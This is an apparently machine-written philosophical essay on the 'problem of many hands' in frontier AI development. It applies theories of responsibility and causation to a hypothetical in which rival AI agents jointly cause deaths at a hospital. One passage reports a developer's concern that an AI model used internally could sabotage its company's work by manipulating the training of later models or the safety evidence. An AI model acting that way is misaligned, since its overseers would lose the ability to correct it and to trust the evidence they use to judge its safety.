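# The Problem of Many Hands in Frontier AI Development

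## What the problem of many hands is

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any individual contributor responsible for a harm that many people caused together. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980 while writing about government officials, and other scholars have since applied it to engineering, health care, finance and computing. It also arises among frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. There the contributors include competing companies as well as individuals.

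Suppose three such companies, A, B and C, all sell AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person guiding each step. A is the first to sell an agent that can administer a hospital's network, and it has run every test its published safety policy requires. B had planned twelve weeks of testing for a similar agent, but its customers start leaving for A, so its managers settle for the four weeks they consider essential. C's agent asks a person to approve each change, but C drops this step after customers complain that the other two agents don't ask. A hospital group then buys all three for different departments. One night A's agent changes some network settings, B's agent classifies the change as an intrusion and locks staff out of their accounts, and C's agent restores an old copy of the medication records. In the morning nurses give wrong doses and several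 patients die. Nobody had tested the three agents together, and no law or policy required anyone to.

Every company here has a respectable defence, and so do most of the people who work for them. The engineer who wrote B's intrusion check, for instance, had no say in how long the testing lasted.

### Thompson's statement and his two criteria

Political philosophers in the 1970s wrote a good deal about "dirty hands", the question whether public office can require acts that would be wrong in private life. They tended to picture one official agonising over a decision. Thompson thought this picture overlooked the fact that hardly any government decision has one author. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) argued that because so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. In the reprinted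 essay, *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) called it "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" for political outcomes.

Thompson rejects the two usual responses to the problem. One is hierarchical and assigns responsibility to whoever is at the top. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) returns to a passage in the 1980 article about leaders who announce that they accept full responsibility. The announcement reassures the public that someone is in charge and makes the leader look brave. The leader then typically suffers few consequences, and the search for others who were responsible often stops. C's chief executive could make such a statement the day after the deaths, and it might be that nobody ever asks who approved removing the approval step.

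The other response is to blame only the organisation. This has some appeal because it avoids unfairness to individuals and targets the party with the most money for compensation and the most power to reform. Thompson is willing to see organisations fined or sued, and he doesn't think anyone first has to settle whether an organisation is a moral agent. But he objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, because that makes all its members equally blameworthy or equally excused, however much or little each did. Individuals inside it will bear many of the consequences anyway, and sanctions unrelated to what people did give them little reason to act better.

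So Thompson still assesses the responsibility of individuals, using two criteria he takes to be common to many moral theories. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it (the causal criterion) and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion (the volitional criterion).

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, explained the causal part. An act is ordinarily a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, though he relaxes this test where other people's acts would have been enough by themselves. Passing the test makes a person one causal factor among many. Calling that person an important cause requires a further judgement, often about what others were entitled to expect of someone in that position. His example is an oil company executive whose failures contributed less to a disaster than the actions of managers and workers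 on the rig. If the executive's failures were a dereliction of duty, they may still count among the most important causes. Similarly, B's managers wrote none of the code, but deciding how long to test it was their job.

Finding a responsible individual also depends heavily on how one describes the outcome. Perhaps no individual passes a strict test for causing the environmental damage from an oil spill, but Thompson expects more success in finding who neglected the usual precautions when drilling the well. Likewise, in the hospital case, dozens of people may have contributed to the patients' deaths, but one could probably trace the removal of the approval step to the recorded attendees of a meeting.

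The causal criterion is a threshold that an official either meets or does not, but officials can meet the volitional criterion to different degrees. One official may be more responsible than another because she knew more or had better alternatives. Thompson adds that this ranking does not determine proportionate shares of compensation, though degrees of fault may do so in law.

He thinks that applying these criteria carefully will identify far more responsible individuals than people generally suppose. But he concedes that the harm can exceed the total blame, even after everyone has received the blame they deserve. For example, several deaths seem a good deal worse than the fault of cutting eight weeks from a test plan.

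### A gap in the distribution of responsibility

Thompson treats the problem as a difficulty that patient inquiry can reduce. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2011), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues use climate change as their example and define the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that one may consider morally problematic. Such a gap may remain even after the inquiry is complete. Whether it is problematic depends on why anyone wants to distribute responsibility. If the aim is to compensate the patients' families, an absence of blame matters little as long as somebody pays, but compensation alone won't ensure that somebody tests agents together next time.

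Van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their co-authors gave a sharper definition in a 2015 book. According to the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any individual in it responsible for that outcome. Such a case is called a responsibility gap. The definition is quite demanding, because there is no gap if even one person is responsible for the deaths, though a gap remains if a manager is to blame only for cutting the tests. The collective must also be something that others can reasonably hold responsible, and whether three rivals with no common aim meet that condition depends on which types of collective one recognises.

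Van de Poel and colleagues work with an account on which an individual deserves blame only if five conditions hold: moral agency, a causal contribution, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. Thompson's criteria already cover three of these, since ignorance is a lack of knowledge and compulsion a lack of freedom. Agency is seldom in doubt for adult employees. Wrongdoing is the addition that matters most here, because a person can knowingly and freely contribute to a harm without breaching any duty, as A's managers may have done. A gap can also open when contributors fail different conditions. B's engineer may instead have lacked knowledge, and a junior developer at C may have lacked any real choice. If everyone else also fails at least one condition, no individual deserves blame.

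The 2015 book distinguishes five meanings of responsibility, and blame is only one of them. Virtue and obligation concern what people should do, while accountability, blameworthiness and liability concern what has already happened.

| Meaning | What it amounts to | Example from the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | Taking on duties of one's own accord, and with judgement | A safety engineer at A asks, without instructions, how the agent will behave on a network that it shares with rivals' agents. |
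| Obligation | Having to see to it that something comes about | B's head of testing must see to it that the agent passes its checks before the sale. |
| Accountability | Owing others an explanation of what one did | C's executives owe the hospital an explanation of why they dropped the approval step. |
| Blameworthiness | Deserving blame | B's managers deserve blame if they knew that the cancelled tests covered account lockouts and had no good reason to cancel them. |
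| Liability | Owing a remedy | The companies owe compensation to the patients' families. |

There can be a gap in any one of these senses without a gap in the others. At the hospital, a gap in obligation led to a gap in blame. Nobody had the duty to test the agents together, so nobody could be blamed afterwards for breaching it.

It is not obvious who should have had that duty. Van de Poel and Sand (2018), in *Varieties of responsibility*, treat allocating responsibilities to innovators as a philosophical problem in its own right, because innovation involves many agents. One suggestion in the 2015 book is to give a duty to whoever is best placed to carry it out. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that, for a consequentialist at least, this can't be the whole rule, because the best-placed party might do more good by spending its effort elsewhere. A might well raise the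 same objection to testing its competitors' products.

### Responsibility gaps, accountability gaps and unpredictable machines

Thompson and van de Poel use "accountability" differently. For Thompson, responsibility means contributing to an outcome, and accountability means being required to answer for it or facing sanctions. C's executives are accountable in van de Poel's sense because they owe the hospital an explanation, even if nobody asks for one. They are accountable in Thompson's sense only if somebody makes them give it.

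In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) borrow a model of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens that fits Thompson's usage well. In this model, accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as an oversight committee, a government agency or even a journalist. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain itself to the forum and may face sanctions.

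An accountability gap occurs when someone is responsible but no institution makes them answer or bear a consequence. Suppose B's test plan shows that the managers knew the risk and ignored it. There is then no responsibility gap, since at least one person deserves blame for the deaths. But if no court or regulator ever obtains the plan, those managers will go on as before. According to Thompson, the commission on the September 11 attacks declined to judge the individuals who made the key decisions, although it might have found some who had failed. The two gaps look alike from the outside, because in both a serious harm occurs and nobody answers for it. However, they need different remedies. A forum with stronger powers can close an accountability gap, but if nobody did anything blameworthy, the remedy has to start earlier, with the duties people have before the harm.

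Thompson also counts it as a failure when people are held accountable for something they were not responsible for, as when a company dismisses a junior employee who could not have prevented what happened.

Some writers describe a further gap, which the machine itself creates. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines produce outcomes for which nobody can justly be held responsible. In his view, responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies how the machine will behave. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. A machine that keeps learning after its sale changes the rules by which it operates, so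 neither party can predict its behaviour. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that adjusts its parameters to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay.

This gap can arise with only one maker and one user. The problem of many hands can arise without any learning machine, as it does in oil spills and bank failures. The two problems can also occur together, as at the hospital, where nobody foresaw how the agents would affect one another.

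How far unpredictability excuses a developer is open to dispute. Matthias grants in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, though he adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. Thompson limits the excuse further, holding that an executive can be responsible for a mistake he did not foresee if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Cooper and colleagues add that better debugging tools can turn an error programmers used to call inevitable into one that may be plain negligence. They also note that machine learning can have the opposite effect, because it brings statistical errors that developers can more plausibly present as inherent. These points make Matthias's gap look narrower than he suggests, since it covers only failures of a kind that no competent developer could have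 expected, and not every failure whose details surprised the developer.

### Hands within a company and across an industry

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described many hands in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. She is also a co-author of the 2022 paper, in which Cooper and colleagues restate her analysis. Hands multiply, on this account, at four levels:

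- Companies and other institutions produce software in settings where no one person is responsible for all the development decisions.
- Different groups of engineers write different parts, which often depend on software from outside.
- The system interacts with other systems, which may be unreliable or fit together badly.
- Hardware contributes as well, and it can be hard to tell whether the fault lay in the code, the physical machine or the interface between them.

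All four can operate at once. The hospital deaths are mainly an example of the third, and the hospital group that put the agents on one network also contributed to them.

Machine learning adds more people to the process. One group may define the task and assemble the data, and another may choose the type of model and the training procedure. Developers then run the training many times and keep the version that does best on a measure they have picked, and other people monitor the system after release. A bias in the dataset can grow during the later steps. Many products also start from a model that another company trained, which was itself the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address. This seems right for harms that arise inside one company, at least where the company keeps records of who chose the data and who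 signed off on the tests.

The discussion so far concerns people and firms that supply one another with something, such as a dataset, a software library or a trained model. An investigator can in principle trace each contribution to its source, even if it takes years. Several companies contributed to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and Thompson observed in 2014 that the investigations and court cases had not entirely settled which of them were responsible. This account is harder to apply to rival developers, because one supplies nothing to another, has no authority over it, and may never communicate with it.

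In late 2026, the main frontier developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the leading ones in China include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. People describe them as racing because when one releases a strong new model, another soon releases a competing one, and because customers and investors tend to favour whoever is ahead. A company that pauses for more testing bears the disadvantages of the delay alone, while much of the safety benefit goes to everyone.

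Rivals therefore contribute to one another's conduct by changing the consequences of each choice. In the hospital case, A contributed to the deaths directly through the settings its agent changed. It also contributed by selling first, which led B to give up eight weeks of testing and helped persuade C to drop its approval step. The network logs would record the changed settings but not the pressure on B and C, and A's managers could reply that another company would soon have applied that pressure anyway.

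## What one developer causes when rivals would have done the same

A's managers could reply that another company would soon have put the same pressure on B and C. This is an example of the replacement excuse, the claim that an act makes no difference because someone else would have done it. The excuse concerns only the causal condition for blame, so the managers could offer it even if they had known every risk and acted freely. Whether it works depends a good deal on what counts as a cause.

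### The but-for test and the NESS test

The but-for test, the usual test of causation in law and ordinary life, counts an act as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This works well for the hospital case if each of the three agents did something necessary for the patients' deaths. All three companies then count as causes, which is fine, because a harm can have many necessary conditions.

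The but-for test fails when a harm is overdetermined, meaning that it would still have happened if any one contributor had acted differently. Suppose that on another night A's agent and B's agent delete the medication records at the same moment. The hospital has no backup, and patients die. If A's agent had left the records alone, B's agent would still have deleted them, so A's deletion was not a but-for cause of the deaths. The same is true of B's deletion. The test therefore implies that neither company caused the deaths, even though together they destroyed the records.

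The NESS test avoids this result. The letters stand for "necessary element of a sufficient set", and an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, use it in a formal theory of responsibility for joint action, and they trace the idea through H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's work on causation in the law to John Stuart Mill. For A's deletion it goes as follows:

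1. Find a set of conditions that includes A's deletion and was sufficient for the deaths. One such set contains A's deletion, the lack of a backup and the nurses' reliance on the records. B's deletion is not in it.
2. Check that every condition in the set actually obtained. They all did.
3. Remove A's deletion and ask whether the remaining conditions are still sufficient. They are not, because a missing backup hurts nobody while the records exist. A's deletion was therefore a cause.

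The same steps show that B's deletion was also a cause. But if C's agent spent the night working on the payroll, C was not a cause, because any sufficient set that includes the payroll work remains sufficient without it.

The NESS test also covers harms that no contributor could have brought about alone. In an example from Braham and van Hees, three walkers find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk that takes two people to lift, and all three lift it. Any two would have been enough, so none of the three was needed. But each walker belongs to a pair that could lift the trunk together and would have failed without them, so under the test all three caused the rescue. Competitive pressure can work the same way. If C's managers would drop the approval step as soon as two rivals sold agents without one, and three rivals already do, then each of the three is a cause of C's decision to drop it, although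 C would have made the same decision if only the other two had done so.

The test lets in too many causes, especially when people failed to act. If someone promises to water a friend's plant and forgets, his failure is a cause of the plant's death, but so is the Queen of England's, since the plant would also have lived if she had watered it. Braham and van Hees reply that one has to decide beforehand whose conduct is in question, and they accept that there is no morally neutral way to do this. An inquiry into the hospital deaths that considers only the three developers therefore leaves out the hospital group that installed the agents together. On their account, responsibility requires an autonomous choice and a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise, as well as causing the harm.

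### Five developers who each carry a 10% risk

Both tests apply after a harm has happened. Beforehand, a developer can only ask how much it adds to the risk. Suppose two more companies, D and E, join the first three, and each of the five has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe so large that a second would add no further harm. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.9⁵, or 59.0%, so the chance of a catastrophe is 41.0%.

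If A leaves the market and nothing else changes, the risk falls from about 41% to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. A's marginal contribution is the difference, about 6.6 percentage points. Each of the other four has the same marginal contribution, so the five add up to 32.8 points. That leaves about 8.1 points of the total risk that aren't part of any developer's marginal contribution.

The missing 8.1 points are the chance of overdetermination, where two or more developers would each have caused a catastrophe, so none of them counts as a cause under the but-for test. A's departure prevents a catastrophe only if A would have caused one and none of the other four would have, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, which is again 6.6%. The five marginal contributions therefore add up to the chance that exactly one developer causes a catastrophe. Treating the results of the NESS test as shares gives too high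 a total. Each developer has a 10% chance of being a cause, so the five shares add up to 50%, which is more than the total risk because the overdetermined cases are counted more than once.

Economists have a standard way of making such shares add up, called the Shapley value. It is the average of what a developer adds when the developers enter the market one at a time, taken over every possible order. The first to enter adds 10 points, the second 9, the third 8.1, the fourth 7.3 and the fifth 6.6. Each developer takes each place equally often, so each gets the average of these figures, 8.2 points. The five shares add up to the full 41.0 points.

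But equal shares can mislead a developer that is deciding what to do. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) described a hundred miners trapped underground. Any four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift, and four are already on their way. A fifth could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handedly. If all five go to the platform and divide the credit equally, each is credited with saving twenty lives, which looks better than saving ten. But the fifth person adds nothing at the platform, and ten people die because he went there. The Shapley value also credits each of the five with twenty lives, so it leads to the same mistake. Equal shares might still be a fair way to divide a compensation bill among the developers, but A can't use them to work out what would happen if it withdrew.

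The result in the example depends heavily on assuming that a second catastrophe would add no damage and that the developers' systems fail independently. If each catastrophe did its own separate damage, A's departure would remove a fifth of the expected damage, and the five developers' marginal contributions would add up exactly to the total. If the developers train their systems in much the same way on much the same data, the systems may well fail together. If all five fail under exactly the same circumstances, the total risk is only 10%, but no single developer can reduce it by leaving.

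### When a rival takes over the risk

So far, A's customers have disappeared when A left. Now suppose that D takes them over and, on top of its own risk, adds the independent 10% chance of catastrophe that A would have carried. The total risk is then 41.0% whether or not A leaves, so A's marginal contribution is zero. If the other four are just as replaceable, all five have a marginal contribution of zero, even though the risk would disappear if they all stopped.

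Replacement does not affect the NESS test in the same way, because the test applies only to conditions that actually held. If A stays and its system causes the catastrophe, A is a cause. D would have run the same risk in A's absence, but it never did, so its willingness is not among the conditions that led to the harm.

Braham and van Hees discuss a similar case with two assassins. The first poisons the victim in the morning, and the second would have shot him in the afternoon otherwise. Only the first causes the death. They point out that the NESS test gives the wrong answer if one counts the second assassin's plan as an act, since a plan to shoot the victim unless he has already been poisoned guarantees his death. One should apply the test to what people did, in the order they did it. Likewise, D is not a cause of A's catastrophe merely because it was ready to take A's place.

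But the NESS test also makes causation partly a matter of luck. If all five developers are equally careless and only B's system fails, then B's system alone caused the catastrophe. A may still have contributed by pressuring B, but one would have to show that separately.

### The excuse that someone else would have done it

Thompson matched each of his criteria for responsibility with the excuses that officials use against it. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of graduate students' notes on his 1980 article, describes two excuses against the causal criterion, though the notes' archivist does not vouch for their accuracy.

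The replacement excuse, or plea of "alternative cause", is that someone else would have done the same thing. Thompson apparently grants that this is often true of officials but does not think it excuses them by itself. It may excuse them when the fault, or what it led to, was relatively harmless. An official may also combine it with a justification, that the replacement would have done worse. One example is Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep a worse person out of it. A developer that says it has to compete because its rivals are more reckless is giving a justification of this kind. It is claiming that its presence makes things better, not just that it makes no difference, and it ought to be able to support that claim with evidence.

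The other excuse is "it's not my job". According to the notes, Thompson accepts it when the official's position was remote from the events. He is more cautious about advisers who recommend an action and leave the decision to someone else, because their responsibility depends on how much influence they had. A consultant who told C's executives that customers disliked the approval step would be in this position.

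The chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" in Parfit's book gives a more general argument against the replacement excuse. In his example, X and Y simultaneously shoot a man, and either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit uses "harm" in a strict sense, on which an act harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it, so neither X nor Y harms the man. If we judge each act solely by its own effects, we must then conclude that neither of them did anything wrong, which Parfit considers absurd. He proposes instead that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

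Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here consists of X and Y. Without this limit, the group could include Fred Astaire, who had nothing to do with the man's death, because the man would have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently. A and B are such a smallest group on the night when both their agents delete the records. Other cases have more than one smallest group. If five people stand on the miners' platform and four would have been enough, any two of them could have stopped the rescue by staying away, and Parfit acknowledges that his rule needs a further claim to deal with this.

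Some philosophers agree with Parfit that such acts can be wrong but dispute his explanation. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argues that one can take sets of acts into account without giving any moral weight to mere participation. *Overdetermination and Obligation* denies that an act's wrongness depends directly on what the group's acts bring about, and suggests that the agents' intentions make the difference. The appeal to intentions is plausible for two people who both want a man dead, but it gives less reason to think that rival developers act wrongly, since they usually intend to win customers and don't want anyone to be hurt.

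Parfit himself gave the best reply to his argument. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) withdraws the appeal to sets of acts and says that "the mistake was mine". He now thinks that an act does harm in the morally relevant sense only if it was necessary for the harm. Philosophers may disagree about whether each shot caused the death, but on this view the answer doesn't matter morally, because neither shot shortened the man's life. Similarly, if the same people would die at the same times whether or not A sold its agent, it is hard to say what is so bad about A's selling it.

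A case from the 1984 book supports this reply. A rescuer can save either one person's life or another person's arm. He knows that somebody else will save the life if he doesn't, but that nobody else can save the arm. Parfit says he should save the arm and ignore the benefit to the first person, which seems right. But if being replaceable means that a rescuer's act does no good in the relevant sense, it is not obvious why a replaceable developer's act should count as doing harm.

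Even so, the 1988 draft does not excuse X and Y. Parfit ties blame to what people had reason to believe when they acted, and this gives different answers depending on the details:

- If neither man knew about the other, both attempted murder. Parfit thinks it would be fair to punish each as severely as a successful murderer. He denies that there is a fixed quantity of blame for them to divide between them.
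- If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly in making the agreement. At that point the death was not yet overdetermined, and each made it more likely that the other would shoot.
- If neither can be sure what the other will do, each should hold back as long as doing so can't make matters worse, because there is some chance that the other will hold back as well.
- If each is certain that the other will shoot and there was no agreement, then his own shot changes nothing. Whether he deserves blame depends on his motives.

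Only the last of these resembles the situation A's managers claim to be in, and they would have trouble showing that they were in it. They would need good reason to be certain that another company was about to sell a similar agent. They would also have to show that they had not helped cause this, for instance by announcing an early release date that made B hurry. Uncertainty weakens the excuse even when the chance of making a difference is small. Suppose there is a 2% chance that A's withdrawal would persuade the other four to stop, and that otherwise D takes over A's risk in full. Withdrawing then lowers the expected risk by 2% of 41 points, or about 0.8 points.

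In the 1984 book, Parfit argues that nobody should ignore small chances when the stakes are very high. A nuclear engineer who disregards a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people is making a serious mistake. Parfit multiplies the size of a possible benefit by the chance that an act will produce it, and the 0.8 points come from the same method. They count against A's excuse without relying on any claim about what the developers do together.

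Braham and van Hees don't think the excuse works even when the replacement is certain. In another of their examples, two snipers shoot the same victim, and the second would have shot whatever the first did. The first sniper could not have prevented the death, but he could have avoided being a cause of it by not shooting. Braham and van Hees think this is enough to make him responsible, provided that not shooting was a reasonable alternative. Their general requirement, the avoidance condition, is that the agent must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make it a cause of the outcome.

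Parfit's later view seems right about whether A should withdraw. If withdrawal would change nothing, A would be giving up its business for no one's benefit. But this doesn't mean that A did not cause a catastrophe that its own system brought about. The victims' families would have good reason to demand an explanation from A, but not from D, which only *would* have done the same. So the replacement excuse does not defeat the causal condition for blame, though it may cast doubt on whether A acted wrongly, which is a separate condition.

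### Why replacement is rarely complete

The excuse is also weaker in practice than in these examples, because a rival seldom does exactly what the departing company would have done. The rival may act later or with different safeguards, and the other companies may respond to it differently.

In the hospital case, the timing could have mattered a great deal. If A had stayed out of the market and the next company had needed three months longer to release its agent, B could have finished its twelve weeks of tests before it came under any pressure. A's managers may be right that another company would "soon" have sold an agent, but whether B would have had time to finish depends on how soon. Delay matters even on Parfit's later view, which holds that a killing is wrong if it shortens the victim's life.

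Safeguards matter because the rival may run A's part of the business more or less safely than A did. Changes in pressure can affect every other company's risk. The table shows how the total risk of 41.0% would change under different assumptions about what happens when A withdraws. The percentages are invented to illustrate the pattern.

| What happens when A withdraws | Total risk | Change in points |
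|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes over A's customers | 34.4% | −6.6 |
| D takes them over with the same 10% risk | 41.0% | 0 |
| D takes them over with better safeguards and a 5% risk | 37.7% | −3.3 |
| D takes them over with worse safeguards and a 15% risk | 44.2% | +3.3 |
| D takes them over with a 10% risk, and weaker competition lets each of the four rivals cut its own risk to 9% | 38.3% | −2.7 |
| D takes them over with a 10% risk, but the four rivals rush to replace A's products and each raises its own risk to 11% | 43.5% | +2.6 |

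Only one row supports the claim that A makes no difference. Each rival's risk moves by just one point, but the effects of pressure are fairly large because A's decision affects four companies at once. It is therefore risky for A to consider only what its own system might do.

In two of the rows, A has reason to stay. If D would be more careless, or if A's departure would set off a rush, withdrawing alone makes things worse, even though everyone would be safer if all five stopped. Parfit's 1988 draft treats this as a coordination problem, because A needs some idea of what the others will do to know what it should do. His argument for holding back in case others do the same does not settle these two cases, because holding back alone does harm. A would have to weigh that harm against the chance that the others follow.

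A developer that argues a rival would have taken its place should be able to name that rival and say when this would have happened and what safeguards the rival would have used. The developer also has an obvious interest in concluding that it would have been replaced. B's managers can say that A would have sold the agent anyway, and A's managers can say the same about B. Even if both predictions are true, each company is using the other's expected conduct to excuse its own.

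### Narrower descriptions of the outcome

Thompson recommends describing the outcome more narrowly to find responsible individuals, and doing so also weakens the replacement excuse. It was not inevitable that this hospital would use an agent that could restore old medication records without asking anybody, even if some company's agent may have been bound to damage some hospital's records eventually, whichever developer left the market. C's managers made this accident possible when they dropped the approval step, and they can't defend themselves by pointing out that other hospitals would have had other accidents.

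Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, make this idea more precise by treating an outcome as having many features, which can have different causes. Their example is a committee hiring one of three economists. Ben and Alice both work on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, while Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is tied, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, because she helped to produce the tie and could have made this result less likely by voting for Charlie. She is not responsible for it hiring a man, since she voted for the only woman. A member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the department hiring a man, but not for it hiring a social choice theorist. The chair is responsible for both.

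This is fragmented responsibility, in which contributors are responsible for different features of one outcome. The hospital deaths have a similar structure. Because of B's managers, an agent with only four weeks of testing was guarding the network. Because of C's managers, nobody had to approve the restoration of the old records, and because of A's managers, this kind of agent was on sale so early. An investigator can look for evidence of each contribution without first deciding who caused the deaths as a whole.

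One can take this too far. In the 1988 draft, Parfit mentions writers who try to rescue the but-for test by describing more precisely the death of the man with two bullets in him. They argue that without X's shot he would have died a slightly different death, from one bullet, so X's shot was necessary for the death he actually died. But this death was no worse for him than the other would have been. Similarly, the patients' families have no reason to care that two commands deleted the records on the second night when one would have been enough. They do have reason to care that C's agent could replace those records without a person's approval, because that made the patients less safe.

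## Ignorance and competitive pressure as excuses

B's managers could accept they helped cause the deaths and still deny they deserve blame. They might say that nobody could have known the agent would lock nurses out, or that they had no real choice about the test plan once customers began leaving for A. These are the excuses of ignorance and compulsion, and Thompson's volitional criterion allows for both. How often they succeed depends on how much a developer ought to know and how bad its alternatives must be to count as compulsion.

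### What a developer has to foresee

Nobody at B predicted that A's agent would change a network setting on a particular night and that B's agent would mistake the change for an intrusion. If blame required such specific foresight, hardly anyone would deserve blame for an accident in a complicated system. Thompson asks only whether a competent executive should have expected that kind of mistake, and he adds a duty to take reasonable precautions to avoid such mistakes or limit the damage. In his oil example, the executive need not have foreseen that a particular drilling team would neglect certain procedures, only that teams sometimes do. Similarly, B's managers only needed to know that security software sometimes mistakes legitimate activity for an attack, which is common knowledge among people who sell it.

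*Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) reaches a similar standard by asking what it means to control a consequence. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person controls a specific consequence of an act if they control the act and can reasonably be expected to believe that the consequence will *or may* follow. B's managers therefore can't excuse themselves by saying that a lockout was unlikely. The "may" presumably covers only possibilities that a competent person in that job would have taken seriously, since covering every remote possibility would make it impossible to sell anything.

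Van de Poel and Sand also describe what such a person has to do in advance. The director of a public transport company is responsible for its passengers' safety, and so must make sure that the company hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and inspects them regularly, and must step in when one of these processes stops working. A director who does all this has met the responsibility even if passengers are then hurt in a storm or a terrorist attack, which no director can prevent. The same reasoning excuses a developer whose agent fails in an entirely new way despite good tests and monitoring, but it doesn't excuse B, which cancelled tests it had planned.

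Ignorance is a better excuse for some people inside a company than for others. Thompson observes that when an organisation is badly designed, those who knew about the defect may not have had the power to fix it, and those with the power may not have known, though often they should have. Companies partly decide who knows what. Until July 2026, for example, Anthropic promised to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, it now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and to give the rest of that staff a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's explanation, that some of the information is too sensitive to circulate widely, is reasonable. But the change means that more employees could honestly say they had not seen a particular warning, while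 those who received the unredacted report could not.

### What developers say they foresee

Frontier developers publish a good deal about the dangers they expect, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance. The same Anthropic policy lists several of these dangers. One is that a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another is that a model widely used inside an AI company could sabotage its work, for example by manipulating how the company trains later models or the evidence it uses to judge their safety. If a model did this, Anthropic could hardly claim that nobody had thought of it, even if the specific method was a surprise.

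Developers also publish their doubts about their own tests. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In May 2025 it had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it knew whether the model needed them. Both seem to be the kind of reasonable precaution Thompson has in mind. If a company admitted such doubts and took no precautions, ignorance would be a weak excuse after an accident, since the company knew its tests might have missed something.

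The mathematician Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that the heads of the leading companies can't claim to be unaware of the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the risk of disaster at between 10 and 25 percent. Both signed a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. These statements defeat a general plea of ignorance, but they are weaker evidence that a developer foresaw a particular accident, because someone who fears human extinction may never have considered what three agents would do on one hospital network. Evidence about specific patterns is more useful, though a developer's published list of them may omit the relevant one.

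Developers could easily neglect interaction between rivals' models, since each mainly tests its own. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, warned that escaped models from different companies might interact unpredictably and amplify one another's harmful behaviour. After such warnings, a developer that sells agents for shared networks would struggle to claim that no competent company could have expected trouble between agents.

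The company that publishes the most about its risks gives investigators most of the evidence against it, while a company that never looked for a danger can truthfully say it didn't know. Thompson's standard removes much of the advantage of not looking, because it is based on what a competent official *should* have expected. The standard works best when one developer has already described the danger publicly, since its rivals then have no good reason for not knowing about it.

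### The avoidance condition

Compulsion excuses people who had no acceptable alternative. The avoidance condition makes this more precise by requiring that the agent had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a cause of the harm. Braham and van Hees compare options by listing what the other parties could realistically have done. The avoidance potential of each of the agent's options is the number of these cases in which the agent would *not* have been a cause of the harm.

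Suppose B can test for four weeks or twelve, and that twelve weeks would have revealed the lockouts. A might sell its agent or wait, and C might keep its approval step or drop it, which makes four cases. Suppose also that the patients die only if A sells, C drops the step and B tests for four weeks. The short test then has an avoidance potential of three, because the patients avoid death in three of the four cases, and the long test has an avoidance potential of four.

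If competition had made it certain that A would sell and C would drop the step, only one case would remain, with figures of zero for the short test and one for the long test. The long test would still do better, so the pressure on A and C would not excuse B. B's own determination to keep up with A would not excuse it either, because Braham and van Hees ask what the *other* parties would realistically do. They note that a sniper does not escape responsibility by being bent on killing his victim.

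So B's excuse depends on whether the longer test was a reasonable alternative, or what they call an "eligible" one. In one of their examples, a carjacker threatens to kill a driver unless he hands over his car, and says he will use it for a bank robbery. The driver gives it up, and innocent people are later injured in the robbery. The driver could have avoided contributing by refusing, but nobody can reasonably demand that he risk his life.

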